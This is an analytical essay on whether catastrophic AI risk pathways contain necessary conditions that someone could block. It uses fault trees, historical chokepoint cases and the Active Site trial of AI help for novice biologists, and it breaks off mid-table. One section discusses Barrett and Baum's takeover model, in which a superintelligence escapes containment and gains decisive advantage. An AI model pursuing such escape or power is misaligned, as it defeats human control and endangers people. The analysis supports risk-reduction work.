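# Do Catastrophic AI Pathways Have Removable Necessary Conditions?

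## What makes a condition necessary, and what makes it removable

Accounts of how artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, which researchers call threat models, usually describe a chain of events. Somebody builds a system with certain abilities, somebody else misuses it or fails to control it, the safeguards don't work, and a very large number of people die. Researchers write threat models partly to find places to intervene. The chain suggests that if every step is necessary for the harm, preventing any one step prevents the harm. Proposals to limit access to computer chips or withhold dangerous biological knowledge rely on some version of this reasoning.

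If only one chain of events can lead to a harm, breaking any necessary link prevents it. If several chains can lead to the same harm, breaking a link that belongs to only one of them leaves the others intact. All the chains may also share a link that nobody can break. Philosophers and safety engineers developed most of the terms for distinguishing these cases well before anyone applied them to AI.

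### Pathways and harms

A pathway is one sequence of events and conditions that together would produce a given harm. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) drew pathways as flowcharts for six risks, defining catastrophic harm as harm on the scale of several million deaths or a severe disruption of the global order. In the flowchart for biological weapons, a developer releases an AI design tool and a malicious actor uses it as a step toward releasing a disease agent. Chin marks opportunities to intervene upstream, by limiting what the tool can do, or downstream, by making a pandemic less likely or less severe. Chin acknowledges that each flowchart shows only one scenario and that other plausible ones exist, so showing that a measure blocks one scenario does not show that it blocks the others.

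Three kinds of danger recur in this literature. Misuse means people deliberately using AI to cause harm. Power-seeking means an AI system gaining or keeping resources and influence in ways its developers did not intend, so it does not require a malicious person. Loss of control means AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with control impossible or extremely costly to regain. This last definition closely follows the wording of *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

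Power-seeking and loss of control are distinct. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes, lists power-seeking as one possible source of loss of control, alongside deception, self-replication and several others. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines loss of control more broadly, including people passively ceding control as well as AI systems actively undermining it. It adds that humans might release highly autonomous systems on purpose, or that AI systems might gradually gain more economic, cultural and governmental influence. Guaranteeing that no AI system would ever seek power would close some of these routes, but the gradual one might stay open, since people can hand over control to systems that never tried to take it.

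### Necessary for what?

A condition is necessary for a harm if the harm cannot occur without it. A condition is sufficient if it guarantees the harm. Conditions are jointly sufficient if they guarantee the harm together, even if other combinations would also produce it. For example, oxygen is necessary for a house fire but far from sufficient. Oxygen, fuel and enough heat are, roughly, jointly sufficient.

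Threat models often call a step "necessary" without saying what it is necessary for. Every step in a well-drawn pathway is necessary *for that pathway*, more or less by construction, because the author should have left out any step the harm could occur without. Calling a step necessary *for the harm by any pathway* requires much more evidence, because the claim covers every possible route, including those nobody has written down yet.

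The philosopher J. L. Mackie gave the standard treatment of the gap between them in *Causes and Conditions* (1965), also using a house fire as his example. Experts investigate and conclude that a short-circuit caused the fire. According to Mackie, they mean that the short-circuit was an indispensable part of a combination of circumstances that was sufficient for the fire. The combination also included the flammable material, the missing sprinkler and some further circumstances, which would not have started a fire without the short-circuit. The short-circuit was not sufficient by itself, because the house would not have caught fire with nothing flammable nearby or with a sprinkler in the right spot. Neither the short-circuit nor the whole combination was necessary, because the house could have caught fire in another way, such as from an overturned oil stove.

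Mackie called a condition of this kind an INUS condition, meaning an *i*nsufficient but *n*ecessary part of a condition that is itself *u*nnecessary but *s*ufficient. Later versions of the definition replace "necessary" with "non-redundant", for a reason Mackie had already given in the 1965 paper. A factor can be non-redundant in its combination and still be replaceable, because a different factor, combined with the same remaining ones, would also be sufficient. For example, the oil stove could substitute for the short-circuit if the same curtains were nearby and the sprinkler were still missing. More generally, a substitute is another capability, input, actor or route that serves the same function as a blocked one.

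Suppose someone lists every minimal combination of factors that would burn the house down and joins them with "or". Assuming that every fire has a cause, the list as a whole is necessary and sufficient for the fire. A factor is necessary for the fire only if it appears in every combination, since a factor that appears in just some of them is necessary only for those. To prevent a harm by removing a single condition, we therefore have to find a factor that appears in every combination that would produce the harm.

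A condition that was necessary for a past disaster may not be necessary for future ones. No stove had overturned on the day of the fire, so without the short-circuit the house would not have burned. Mackie, borrowing a phrase from the philosopher Konrad Marc-Wogau, calls this being necessary *post factum*, meaning necessary given which other causes happened to be absent on that occasion. Accident investigators often establish this kind of necessity, but a town that rewired every house because of their findings would still have fires from other causes, such as overturned stoves.

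In another of Mackie's examples, a cricket team's wicket-keeper (the fielder behind the batsman), who is also one of its good batsmen, is hurt during a match. He cannot bat in the second innings, and his replacement drops a vital catch. Either misfortune alone would have lost the team the match. This is overdetermination, in which a harm has two or more causes at once, each enough by itself, so removing only one does not prevent the harm. But the injury caused both misfortunes, and without it the team would have won. When either of two causes would be enough, it can help to look for an earlier cause they share. Overdetermination also arises with AI when two models could each have given the same help, which is a difficulty for Meta's test of whether one model "uniquely enables" a catastrophe.

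Whether this analysis defines causation is a separate dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* presents Mackie's proposal as a minimum that causes must meet. *Reductive INUS theory* argues that theories of this family fail as full definitions, giving an example in which even a recent, unusually strict version cannot single out one causal structure. Prevention doesn't require a definition of causation, but it does require knowing which conditions must occur together and which are alternatives.

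### Fault trees and blocking sets

Engineers draw that pattern as a fault tree, a method Bell Labs devised in the 1960s to analyze a ballistic missile. An early calculation for the Apollo program gave an unacceptably low chance of bringing astronauts back from the moon, which put NASA off quantitative risk analysis until after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The nuclear industry adopted the method after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) became the US nuclear regulator's manual.

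The analyst puts the unwanted event at the top of a fault tree and works backward. In *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) advise thinking "myopically" by finding only the immediate causes of each event, then the immediate causes of those, rather than jumping to the root. Gates connect each event to the ones beneath it. An event above an AND gate occurs only if all the gate's inputs occur, while an event above an OR gate needs only one.

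Take a small tree with five conditions:

Catastrophe = A and ((B and C) or (D and E))

Suppose attackers have two possible plans. One needs conditions A, B and C, and the other needs A, D and E. A has a probability of 0.5, each of the others has a probability of 0.4, and all five are independent. Ruijters and Stoelinga, in *Fault Tree Analysis*, give the rules for independent events: multiply the probabilities at an AND gate, and at an OR gate take one minus the probability that every input fails to occur. B and C therefore hold together with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and so do D and E. The probability that at least one pair holds is 1 − (0.84 × 0.84), or about 0.294. Multiplying by 0.5 for A gives a risk of about 0.147.

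| What changes | Calculation | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 × (1 − 0.84 × 0.84) | 0.147 |
| Someone removes B | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 | 0.08 |
| Someone removes B, and attackers raise D to 0.7 | 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.4 | 0.14 |
| Someone halves A | 0.25 × (1 − 0.84 × 0.84) | 0.074 |
| Someone removes A | 0 × (1 − 0.84 × 0.84) | 0 |

Removing B shuts down one plan completely and cuts the risk by nearly half. The attackers then shift their effort from that plan to the second, which raises D to 0.7 and brings the risk back up to 0.14. Almost all of the benefit is gone, even though B is still completely blocked. Someone who checked only whether B was blocked would conclude that the intervention had fully succeeded. Halving A reduces the risk slightly more than removing B did before the attackers adapted, because A multiplies everything below it.

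A blocking set is a smallest group of conditions whose removal closes every known pathway, "smallest" in the sense that leaving out any member would open one again. Fault-tree engineers call it a minimal path set. Ruijters and Stoelinga describe a mechanical way to find these sets: turn every AND into an OR, turn every OR into an AND, and read each condition as its own absence. The small tree becomes "no A, or ((no B or no C) and (no D or no E))", and multiplying out the brackets leaves five blocking sets:

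- A
- B and D
- B and E
- C and D
- C and E

Only A forms a blocking set by itself, so only A is necessary for every pathway to the catastrophe in the tree. B is necessary only for the first plan and is an INUS condition for the catastrophe.

The last row of the table is based on the assumption that someone can remove A, which the logic doesn't support. A condition is removable if some identifiable actor could block it in practice and keep it blocked. Oxygen, for example, is part of every combination of conditions that burns a house down, but it isn't practical for a fire department to remove it from people's homes. If someone can bring A to zero and hold it there, A is the only removable necessary condition in this tree. Otherwise the tree has none, and prevention requires blocking two conditions at once.

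The arithmetic also assumed that the events were independent, which real threats rarely are. Ruijters and Stoelinga give the extreme case of an AND gate whose two inputs are the same event, with a probability of 0.1. Multiplying gives 0.01, but the right answer is 0.1. Engineers call a less extreme version a common cause failure, as when a machine part and its spare share a manufacturing defect. In the small tree, if B and C always occurred together, the probability of both would be 0.4 instead of 0.16, and the total risk would rise from 0.147 to 0.248.

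Hidden connections can also help the defender. If B and D turn out to be the same condition, the tree simplifies to "A and B and (C or E)", the risk is 0.128, and B becomes a blocking set on its own. It is generally useful to check whether pathways that look separate share an input.

EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, calls a model "conjunctive" if several conditions must all hold (an AND gate) and "disjunctive" if any one of several is enough (an OR gate). Its example of a conjunctive model is the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI, which has six conditions, and its example of a disjunctive one comes from the AI safety researcher Nate Soares. The disaster can be no more probable than the least probable condition in a conjunctive model, and no less probable than the most probable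 condition in a disjunctive one. The choice of model therefore affects the estimate before anyone assigns probabilities, because each condition added to an AND gate can only lower the total and each alternative added to an OR gate can only raise it. The entry treats both forms as simplifications, since real disasters mix the two.

### A published tree for superintelligence

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, applied the engineers' method to AI. Their top event is a global catastrophe that an artificial superintelligence causes, meaning an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. The story underneath runs as follows. Humans build a "seed AI" that can improve its own software or hardware. It produces smarter and smarter successors, in what people call a takeoff, until one or more of them has a "decisive strategic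 advantage", enough superiority to dominate the world. It then uses that advantage catastrophically. The third layer of the tree holds six conditions:

- A takeoff to superintelligence is possible at all.
- Humans create a seed AI.
- Containment fails, so the superintelligence gains its decisive advantage.
- Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
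- Nothing deters the superintelligence from acting unsafely.

Barrett and Baum write that the six "must all be in place", and that if any is missing there will be no takeoff or no catastrophe. That seems like very good news, because there would then be six blocking sets with one member each, whereas the small tree had only one such set.

Some of the six conditions, however, are beyond human control. No government can change whether a takeoff is possible, and some of the scholars Barrett and Baum cite doubt that it is. A superintelligence would itself determine whether to make its own goals safe. Barrett and Baum also report the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that an AI with a decisive strategic advantage would be undeterrable. The other three conditions concern whether people build a superintelligence, contain it and give it safe goals, and each of these breaks down into further conditions.

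The creation of a seed AI sits above an OR gate, so any one of its inputs is enough: an AI with roughly human-level general intelligence, a specialist that is good at AI research but below human level at most other things, a design that borrows partly from the brain, an emulation of a whole human brain, or one of the catch-all branches for anything nobody has thought of. Brain emulation requires scanning a brain, translating the scan into digital form and simulating the result, so blocking any of these steps would close that branch but no other. Removing the condition "humans create a seed AI" requires closing every branch. Barrett and Baum consider review boards that could halt risky projects or cut off their funding. They suggest that such boards might work better on brain-like designs, which could need large dedicated projects, than on an AI that emerges from existing networks. A national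 board may also have no power over projects in other countries, and may not find out about secret ones.

Barrett and Baum describe containment failure inconsistently. They first write that containment fails if limits on the takeoff fail *or* if containment of the finished superintelligence fails. They then restate this as a seed AI taking off *and* the resulting superintelligence escaping containment. Humans need both protections to work under the first version, but only one under the second.

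They are more explicit about the same problem with safe goals, where they label gates "AND/OR?" because they don't know which logic holds. Developers might build safety measures into the seed AI before launch, and they might also correct the AI's goals during the takeoff. If catastrophe requires both efforts to fail, success at either one is enough to prevent it. If failure at either is sufficient for catastrophe, people need both to succeed, for instance because correcting an AI during takeoff may only work when its designers made it open to correction beforehand. The tree doesn't show which logic is right, because its boxes are identical in both cases and it carries no probabilities.

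Even with all these branches, the six conditions remain necessary within Barrett and Baum's model, but that depends on what the model covers. It includes only superintelligence that arises through recursive self-improvement. Barrett and Baum acknowledge that other AI scenarios might also do great harm, but they set those aside. Stamatelatos and colleagues make this choice a formal step, in which the analyst decides which contributors to include before constructing the tree. "No seed AI, no catastrophe" is true of everything Barrett and Baum included, but not of a person who uses an ordinary AI tool to help spread a disease. It also fails for the gradual loss of control in one of Chin's flowcharts, where AI displaces human labor until people cannot afford to meet their basic needs, without any takeoff. In a larger tree with "AI catastrophe" at the top, Barrett and Baum's whole diagram would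 be one input to an OR gate, and their six conditions would each be necessary only for that branch.

The definition of the harm also affects which conditions are necessary. Barrett and Baum assume, for the sake of analysis, that humanity's losing control of its own destiny is not in itself a catastrophe, though they call this position contestable. Someone who thinks it is a catastrophe would move the top event down to the point where the superintelligence gains its decisive advantage. Safe goals and deterrence would then no longer prevent the harm, and the change of definition alone would reduce the number of necessary conditions from six to three.

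### Three questions for any proposed chokepoint

Anyone who proposes to prevent a harm by removing a condition has three questions to answer.

A condition is necessary if every pathway to the harm requires it. We can't judge this until the proposer has named the harm and specified which pathways to consider. Even then, the judgment covers only known pathways. A new pathway can make a necessary condition optional, but never the reverse.

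*Can someone block it, and keep it blocked?* An answer should include a specific actor, such as a company, a regulator or a group of governments, the means that actor has, and how long it could sustain them. "Humanity could refrain" doesn't count, because humanity doesn't make decisions as a single actor. A partial block may still be worth having, as halving A was, but the claim is then that it lowers the risk, not that it prevents the catastrophe.

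*Does anything replace it once it is blocked?* Strictly speaking, this repeats the question about pathways, since a condition with a working substitute was never necessary. In practice it needs asking separately, because people usually list pathways as they stand today. Nobody has much reason to develop the second-best route until the best one is blocked.

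## Four attempts outside AI to prevent harm by controlling one factor

Four cases outside AI help show whether controlling a single factor can prevent harm, and enough time has passed to see how each turned out. In three of them, governments or industries controlled the factor: the material for nuclear weapons, the toxicity of household gas in Britain, and the ingredients of methamphetamine. In the fourth, a Japanese cult's biological weapons program failed without anybody blocking it.

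### The material for nuclear weapons

In the spring of 1964 the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons for the US government, asked two physicists who had just finished their doctorates to design an atomic bomb using only published sources. A third joined in 1965. They could run calculations on the laboratory's computers, but their supervisors dealt with them only in writing so that nobody could give away an answer through a facial expression. The laboratory called the project the Nth Country Experiment, after intelligence analysts' worry that an unknown number of countries would follow France, the fourth to test a bomb. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that gets government records declassified, has published redacted files from the project.

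By the end of 1966 the physicists had a final design. James Frank, a veteran weapons designer, later told them that it would have exploded with about the force of the Hiroshima bomb. The work took three person-years. They had picked the harder of two basic designs, partly because they found it more interesting, and they said they could have finished the other one much sooner.

The plutonium was the expensive part. The physicists assumed a program making five to ten weapons a year. Their report estimated that the plutonium facility would cost about $60 million in the money of the time, plus about $10 million a year for fuel and several hundred staff. Their hypothetical country could afford only one kind of fissile material (the plutonium or highly enriched uranium that sustains a bomb's chain reaction). The National Security Archive still considers access to this material the biggest barrier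 to the spread of nuclear weapons.

The experiment is good evidence that keeping designs secret would not stop a competent government, but weaker evidence that design knowledge is no barrier to anyone. Asked at a briefing whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, since these three ranked in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. Nobody built the design, so the experiment also tested little of the tacit knowledge that a working weapon requires, which is practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions convey poorly. Frank argued that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that transferring real understanding to another country is much harder.

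Control of the material has held fairly well, with some serious failures. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. There are now nine. Israel built its program around a reactor from France, and India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Pakistan enriched uranium using centrifuge designs the metallurgist A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands. North Korea extracted plutonium from its own reactor's fuel and announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. South Africa enriched uranium at home, built six bombs, and later dismantled them.

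All five still needed fissile material, as every nuclear explosion does, but they found another supply. The condition is therefore necessary but only partly removable, because outsiders have often been unable to stop a determined state from making its own material. Denying access has worked much better against smaller groups. As far as anyone knows, no terrorist group has obtained enough material for a bomb, though Robert Selden, one of the three physicists, said decades later that a group with real technical skill and a lot of resources could build one.

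Controls are only part of the reason that nine countries have nuclear weapons rather than 15 or 20. Germany and Japan could both have built them decades ago but chose to rely on American protection instead. Export rules and inspections probably worked as well as they did because most governments weren't trying very hard to get around them, which would make the nuclear case weaker evidence for controls on AI chips.

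### Household gas in Britain

British homes used to burn toxic gas made from coal, which accounted for 40 percent of suicides in England and Wales in 1963. Over the following years the industry removed the toxic component, and by 1975 suicides by gas had almost ceased. Clarke and Mayhew (1988), in *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*, reported that total suicides fell from 5,714 a year to 3,693 over the same period, while suicides kept rising in most other European countries.

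Total suicides fell by 35 percent after the change, even though toxic gas was necessary for only one pathway to suicide. Every other pathway remained open, as a fault tree would have shown.

Few people seem to have switched to another method. Forty percent of 5,714 is about 2,290 deaths. With nothing else changing, the total would have fallen by about that many if nobody had switched, and stayed the same if everyone had. It fell by 2,021, or 88 percent of that maximum. Clarke and Mayhew drew the lesson for crime prevention that even when people have a deep motive, blocking an opportunity need not make them shift to another means, which criminologists call displacement.

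The assumption that nothing else had changed is the weak point in this reasoning. If suicides by other means would otherwise have fallen, some people switched methods even though those suicides appeared stable. If they would otherwise have risen, even fewer people switched than the figures suggest.

Kreitman (1976), in *The coal gas story*, found that suicides by other methods generally increased between 1960 and 1971, markedly in some groups. Gunnell, Middleton and Frankel (2000), in *Method availability and the prevention of suicide*, reexamined the figures for 1950 to 1975 by age and sex. Among women and younger men, a rise in suicides by one other method partly offset the fall in gas suicides. Among older men, suicides by that method rose only slightly and suicides by all remaining methods also fell, so something besides the change in gas was probably helping that group.

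The evidence from other countries is less clear. Lim, Buckley and colleagues (2021), in *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates*, collected national data from 62 studies. In Scotland, gas suicides fell by 4.0 per 100,000 people between 1962 and 1975, but total suicides fell by only 0.9, so increases in other methods offset about three quarters of the decline. In the Netherlands, the total rose by 31 percent. Clarke and Mayhew (1989), in *Crime as Opportunity*, argued that suicide was becoming more common in both places for unrelated reasons, though their evidence could not rule out that people had switched methods.

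The Dutch numbers partly support them. Gas suicides fell by 13.6 per million people, while suicides by other methods rose by 34.2 per million. Even if everyone who would have used gas had switched to another method, more than half of that increase must have had another cause.

Lim and colleagues also compared 29 restrictions on poisons of all kinds. If a death in another category had replaced every death prevented, the line through their data would have had a slope of −1. The slope was −0.06, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.25 to 0.14, so they found no sign that deaths generally shifted to other categories. I would not rely too heavily on this result for Britain.

 

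The comparison of the 1963 and 1975 totals ignores trends that were already under way. Suicides by other methods rose more often after restrictions on household gas than after any other restriction, with rises in England, Wales, Scotland and five other countries. For England and Wales, the review gives a rise of 28 percent, which would mean considerably more switching than the totals suggest, though the figure comes from a different study and different years. The review is still one of the better ones available. *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* (Steeg, Ledden and colleagues, 2025) graded its quality moderate to high and gave the lowest grade to 12 of the 20 reviews it examined. On this evidence, other methods did not fully replace gas in England and Wales, though some people probably switched.

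Timing may explain why so many people did not switch to another method. *Controlling Access to Suicide Means* points out that suicidal crises are usually short, so even a delay can last until the danger has passed. The block was also unusually complete. Natural gas generally replaced coal gas within about ten years, the change did not depend on households cooperating, and nobody had a reason to bring the toxic supply back.

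### The ingredients of methamphetamine

Drug producers have a more durable motive, since every week without a product costs them money. In mid-1995 the US government disrupted the supply of methamphetamine's precursors, the chemicals that become part of the drug's molecule. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) report in *The War on Drugs* that the price tripled and purity fell from 90 percent to 20 percent. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions halved, admissions for treatment fell by 35 percent, and use among arrestees fell by 55 percent. Property and violent crime did not fall substantially.

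The price returned to its old level within four months. Purity, admissions and arrests approached their earlier levels within eighteen months. In *It's hard to change a market*, Shostack quotes the economists, who concluded that this was possibly the Drug Enforcement Administration's greatest success against the supply of a major drug. They attributed the success to the small number of sources for the ingredients, and doubted that the same approach would work as well for cocaine or heroin.

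Regulators spent more than a decade afterward closing gaps. *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets* (Giommoni, 2024) reviews research on 26 regulations in the United States, Canada and Mexico, 21 of them aimed at methamphetamine. A 1995 US law left out medicines that combined a precursor with other active ingredients. Rules in 1996 and 1997 covered those medicines but exempted some small packages. Later rules cut the amount a customer could buy, and from 2006 sellers had to keep the medicines behind the counter and check buyers' identification. Mexico began restricting imports in 2005 and banned nearly all uses in 2008.

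Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013) estimate in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* that these state rules on over-the-counter medicines cut the number of the laboratories they targeted by 36 percent. But counting laboratories only shows whether one pathway is closed. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker found no effect on the drug's price when Mississippi began to require a prescription for these medicines. They concluded that such laws can reduce the number of small laboratories without much effect on drug use, because production may move out of state.

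Production did move, and the method changed too. Manufacturers in Mexico adopted one that starts from a different chemical and can make purer methamphetamine on a larger scale. By 2010 this method supplied most of the methamphetamine in the United States, according to *The influence of transformations in supply on methamphetamine initiation*. The original precursors had been necessary for the older method but not for making the drug, and the replacement turned out to be better for large producers.

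*Potency-Enhancing Synthetics in the Drug Overdose Epidemic* describes the Mexican product as cheaper and purer than the stimulants it displaced, and reports that US overdose deaths involving psychostimulants rose by 625 percent between 2012 and 2019. The controls can't be blamed for the whole increase. More people were also combining methamphetamine with opioids, and nobody knows how soon producers would have found the new method without pressure from regulators.

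Some precursor controls have lasted longer than the 1995 disruption. *Does Regulating Drug Precursors Affect Illicit Drug Markets?*, a systematic review, covers 37 interventions, of which 14 worked, for between a few months and seven years. The other 23 targeted chemicals that producers weren't using, focused on small operations, or failed when suppliers found new sources and routes. The successes may also be overstated, since Giommoni criticizes an influential group of favorable studies for neglecting other explanations of sudden market changes.

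A control can be worthwhile even if its effect is temporary. *Temporary gains and permanent costs in methamphetamine precursor control* concludes that the controls were probably cost-effective at first. Their benefits then shrank as producers adapted, but the restrictions on ordinary people buying cold medicine were permanent.

### Aum Shinrikyo's other weapon

On March 20, 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo, an apocalyptic Japanese sect, released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway. Thirteen people died and more than 5,500 were injured, according to Zanders in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. The sect had also tried to kill people with biological weapons, but that program failed. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, calls it the most extensive biological weapons program by any non-state group yet discovered.

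Much of what outsiders know about the failure comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011), which drew on long interviews with key members, some of them on death row, according to NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. At the study's launch, covered in GSN's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig stressed that biological work takes "a hands-on feel" and said that the chemical route depended less on it. This is the tacit knowledge Frank had in mind at Livermore, and some people now fear that AI could help supply this kind of laboratory skill.

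Skill was thus a necessary condition for the biological pathway, and the cult's lack of it closed that pathway without a regulator's help. The chemical pathway remained open. Aum was also developing chemical weapons, so it hardly had to look for a substitute, and Bleek concludes that repeated failures did not dissuade it.

The failure did not prevent a deadly attack on a city. It may have done more to prevent deaths in the millions, the threshold that Chin used, because the weapon that worked killed thirteen people. Nobody can say how many a working biological weapon would have killed. Bleek counts only one other known non-state attempt of a similar kind, the letters mailed to US media and politicians in 2001. The case therefore shows that a group can switch weapons, but it is little evidence of how often groups do.

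### Motives, substitutes and the value of delay

| Case | Substitute for the controlled or missing factor | How soon it came into use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | None, though some states found other supplies | Other supplies took years | Nine nuclear states, against a feared 15 or 20 |
| Household gas | Other means, available throughout | At once for some people, never for many | Total suicides down 35 percent in England and Wales |
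| Drug precursors | Other sources, then a different chemical | Price recovered in four months; the new method dominated by 2010 | Large but mostly temporary benefits |
| Aum's biological skill | Chemical weapons | Already in development | An attack that killed thirteen people |

The strength of the motive explains less of this than one might expect. Few motives are stronger than those of a person in a suicidal crisis, yet many people in England and Wales did not turn to another method. They were acting alone, and their motive often passed. Drug producers stay in business for years and earn money from every workaround. They also learn from one another, so a single new production method can eventually supply a whole market. Aum was persistent and had more than one program running. States can persist the longest and spend the most, but most never wanted nuclear weapons badly enough to do so.

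The value of a delay depends partly on whether the harm recurs. Methamphetamine hurts people every month, so the hospital admissions that the 1995 disruption prevented were still a gain after the market recovered. Delaying a single catastrophe helps only if something else changes in the meantime. Defenses may improve, or the motive may fade, as it did in South Africa even after the country had built nuclear bombs. But delay also gives determined people time to find a better route than the one they lost, as the methamphetamine producers did.

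## Biological weapons and the need for laboratory skill

Aum Shinrikyo's difficulty making biological weapons is one reason some researchers doubt that chatbots will lead to a biological catastrophe. In broad outline, an attacker has to want mass harm, plan how to cause it, obtain materials, do the laboratory work and release the result. AI can help with the planning, but laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge. If AI can't supply that knowledge, an untrained person with a chatbot will still fail at that stage.

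Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay on AI and biological risk, compares biology to plumbing and surgery, which people learn by watching someone experienced and then failing many times under supervision. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* adds that, beyond individual skill, a weapons program has to connect its stages and build an organization that lasts, and that written knowledge helps little with either.

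Others think this barrier is weak. According to Harvard's Belfer Center, large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) can already replace some knowledge that used to take decades of experience to acquire. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments that treat tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. One of their cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make a bomb. His case is some evidence that determined amateurs can teach themselves difficult laboratory work, but it involved chemistry, which Danzig thought depended less on hands-on feel than biology did.

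Nobody controls who has laboratory skill, so defenders are relying on attackers to lack it.

### The risk chain model

How much that matters depends on who the attackers are. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, modeled a biological attack as a chain of independent steps. An actor's chance of passing each step rises with the actor's power along an S-shaped curve, so it is close to zero for weak actors, climbs steeply in the middle and levels off near certainty. Power itself follows a power law, which means that weak actors vastly outnumber strong ones. If every step is equally hard, the number of successful attacks to expect from one kind of actor is:

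number of actors × (chance of passing one step)^(number of steps)

The numbers in this example are invented. For every trained group that wants to carry out an attack, 1,000 untrained people want to do so too. Since they all already have the intent, four stages remain. An untrained person has a 10 percent chance of passing each stage, and the trained group has a 90 percent chance.

| Steps remaining | Expected successes, 1,000 untrained people | Expected successes, one trained group |
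|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.81 |

If an attack takes four steps, the trained group is more likely to be responsible, even though untrained people outnumber it a thousand to one. With three steps, the untrained group becomes the more likely source. Sandberg and Nelson similarly found that the expected perpetrator in their model is powerful, but that weaker actors can quickly become the main source of risk as the number of necessary steps falls. The worry about AI and novices is, in effect, that AI will remove a step.

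When some steps toward a biological weapon are harder than others, most failed attempts fail at the hardest one. People who see the need for tacit knowledge as a safeguard are claiming that laboratory work is the hardest step and will stay hard.

### The Active Site trial

By early 2025, AI models were scoring higher than biologists on written tests. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. But only very small studies had examined whether a novice could turn such answers into laboratory results.

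*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that summer in which a nonprofit called Active Site gave 153 novices access to a well-equipped laboratory in Massachusetts for eight weeks. None had more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. Most were undergraduates, and about half came from biological fields. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus then-current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. Everyone first got four hours of training in using LLMs.

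The participants received goals but no instructions. They had to find a method, choose supplies from an inventory that included irrelevant items, and work out how to use the equipment. They could try as often as they liked over 39 four-hour sessions. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group had produced them.

Three of the five tasks together modeled building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that cannot replicate by itself. The main measure was how many people completed all three. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the results for each task.

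| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring genetic material (extension) | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Five people in the internet group completed the core tasks, compared with four in the AI group. The P value was 0.759, so if AI made no difference, a result at least this favorable to the AI group would occur by chance about three times in four.

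The trial's nine successes are too few to support a firm conclusion. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. The confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial is decent evidence against a very large effect on ordinary novices, but only weak evidence that there was no effect.

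Results on the intermediate steps were more favorable to AI. Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. These results are weaker evidence than 21 independent ones would be, because a group that gets more people started will tend to stay ahead on later steps. A statistical model of how far people got gave a probability of 81 to 96 percent that AI helped, depending on the task. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Pooling all five tasks after the fact, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

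Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the group without AI became more convinced that AI would have helped them. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph can be useful when an experiment goes wrong. Participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

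The trial also left out parts of the pathway. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and had participants do them separately rather than as one project. A real attacker would face more obstacles than these novices did, but might also have more time and a stronger motive.

### What forecasters had expected

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the results before they came in. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the answers of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. "Uplift" usually means how much better people do a harmful or dual-use task (one with both good and harmful uses) with AI than with other available resources.

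| Completing all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
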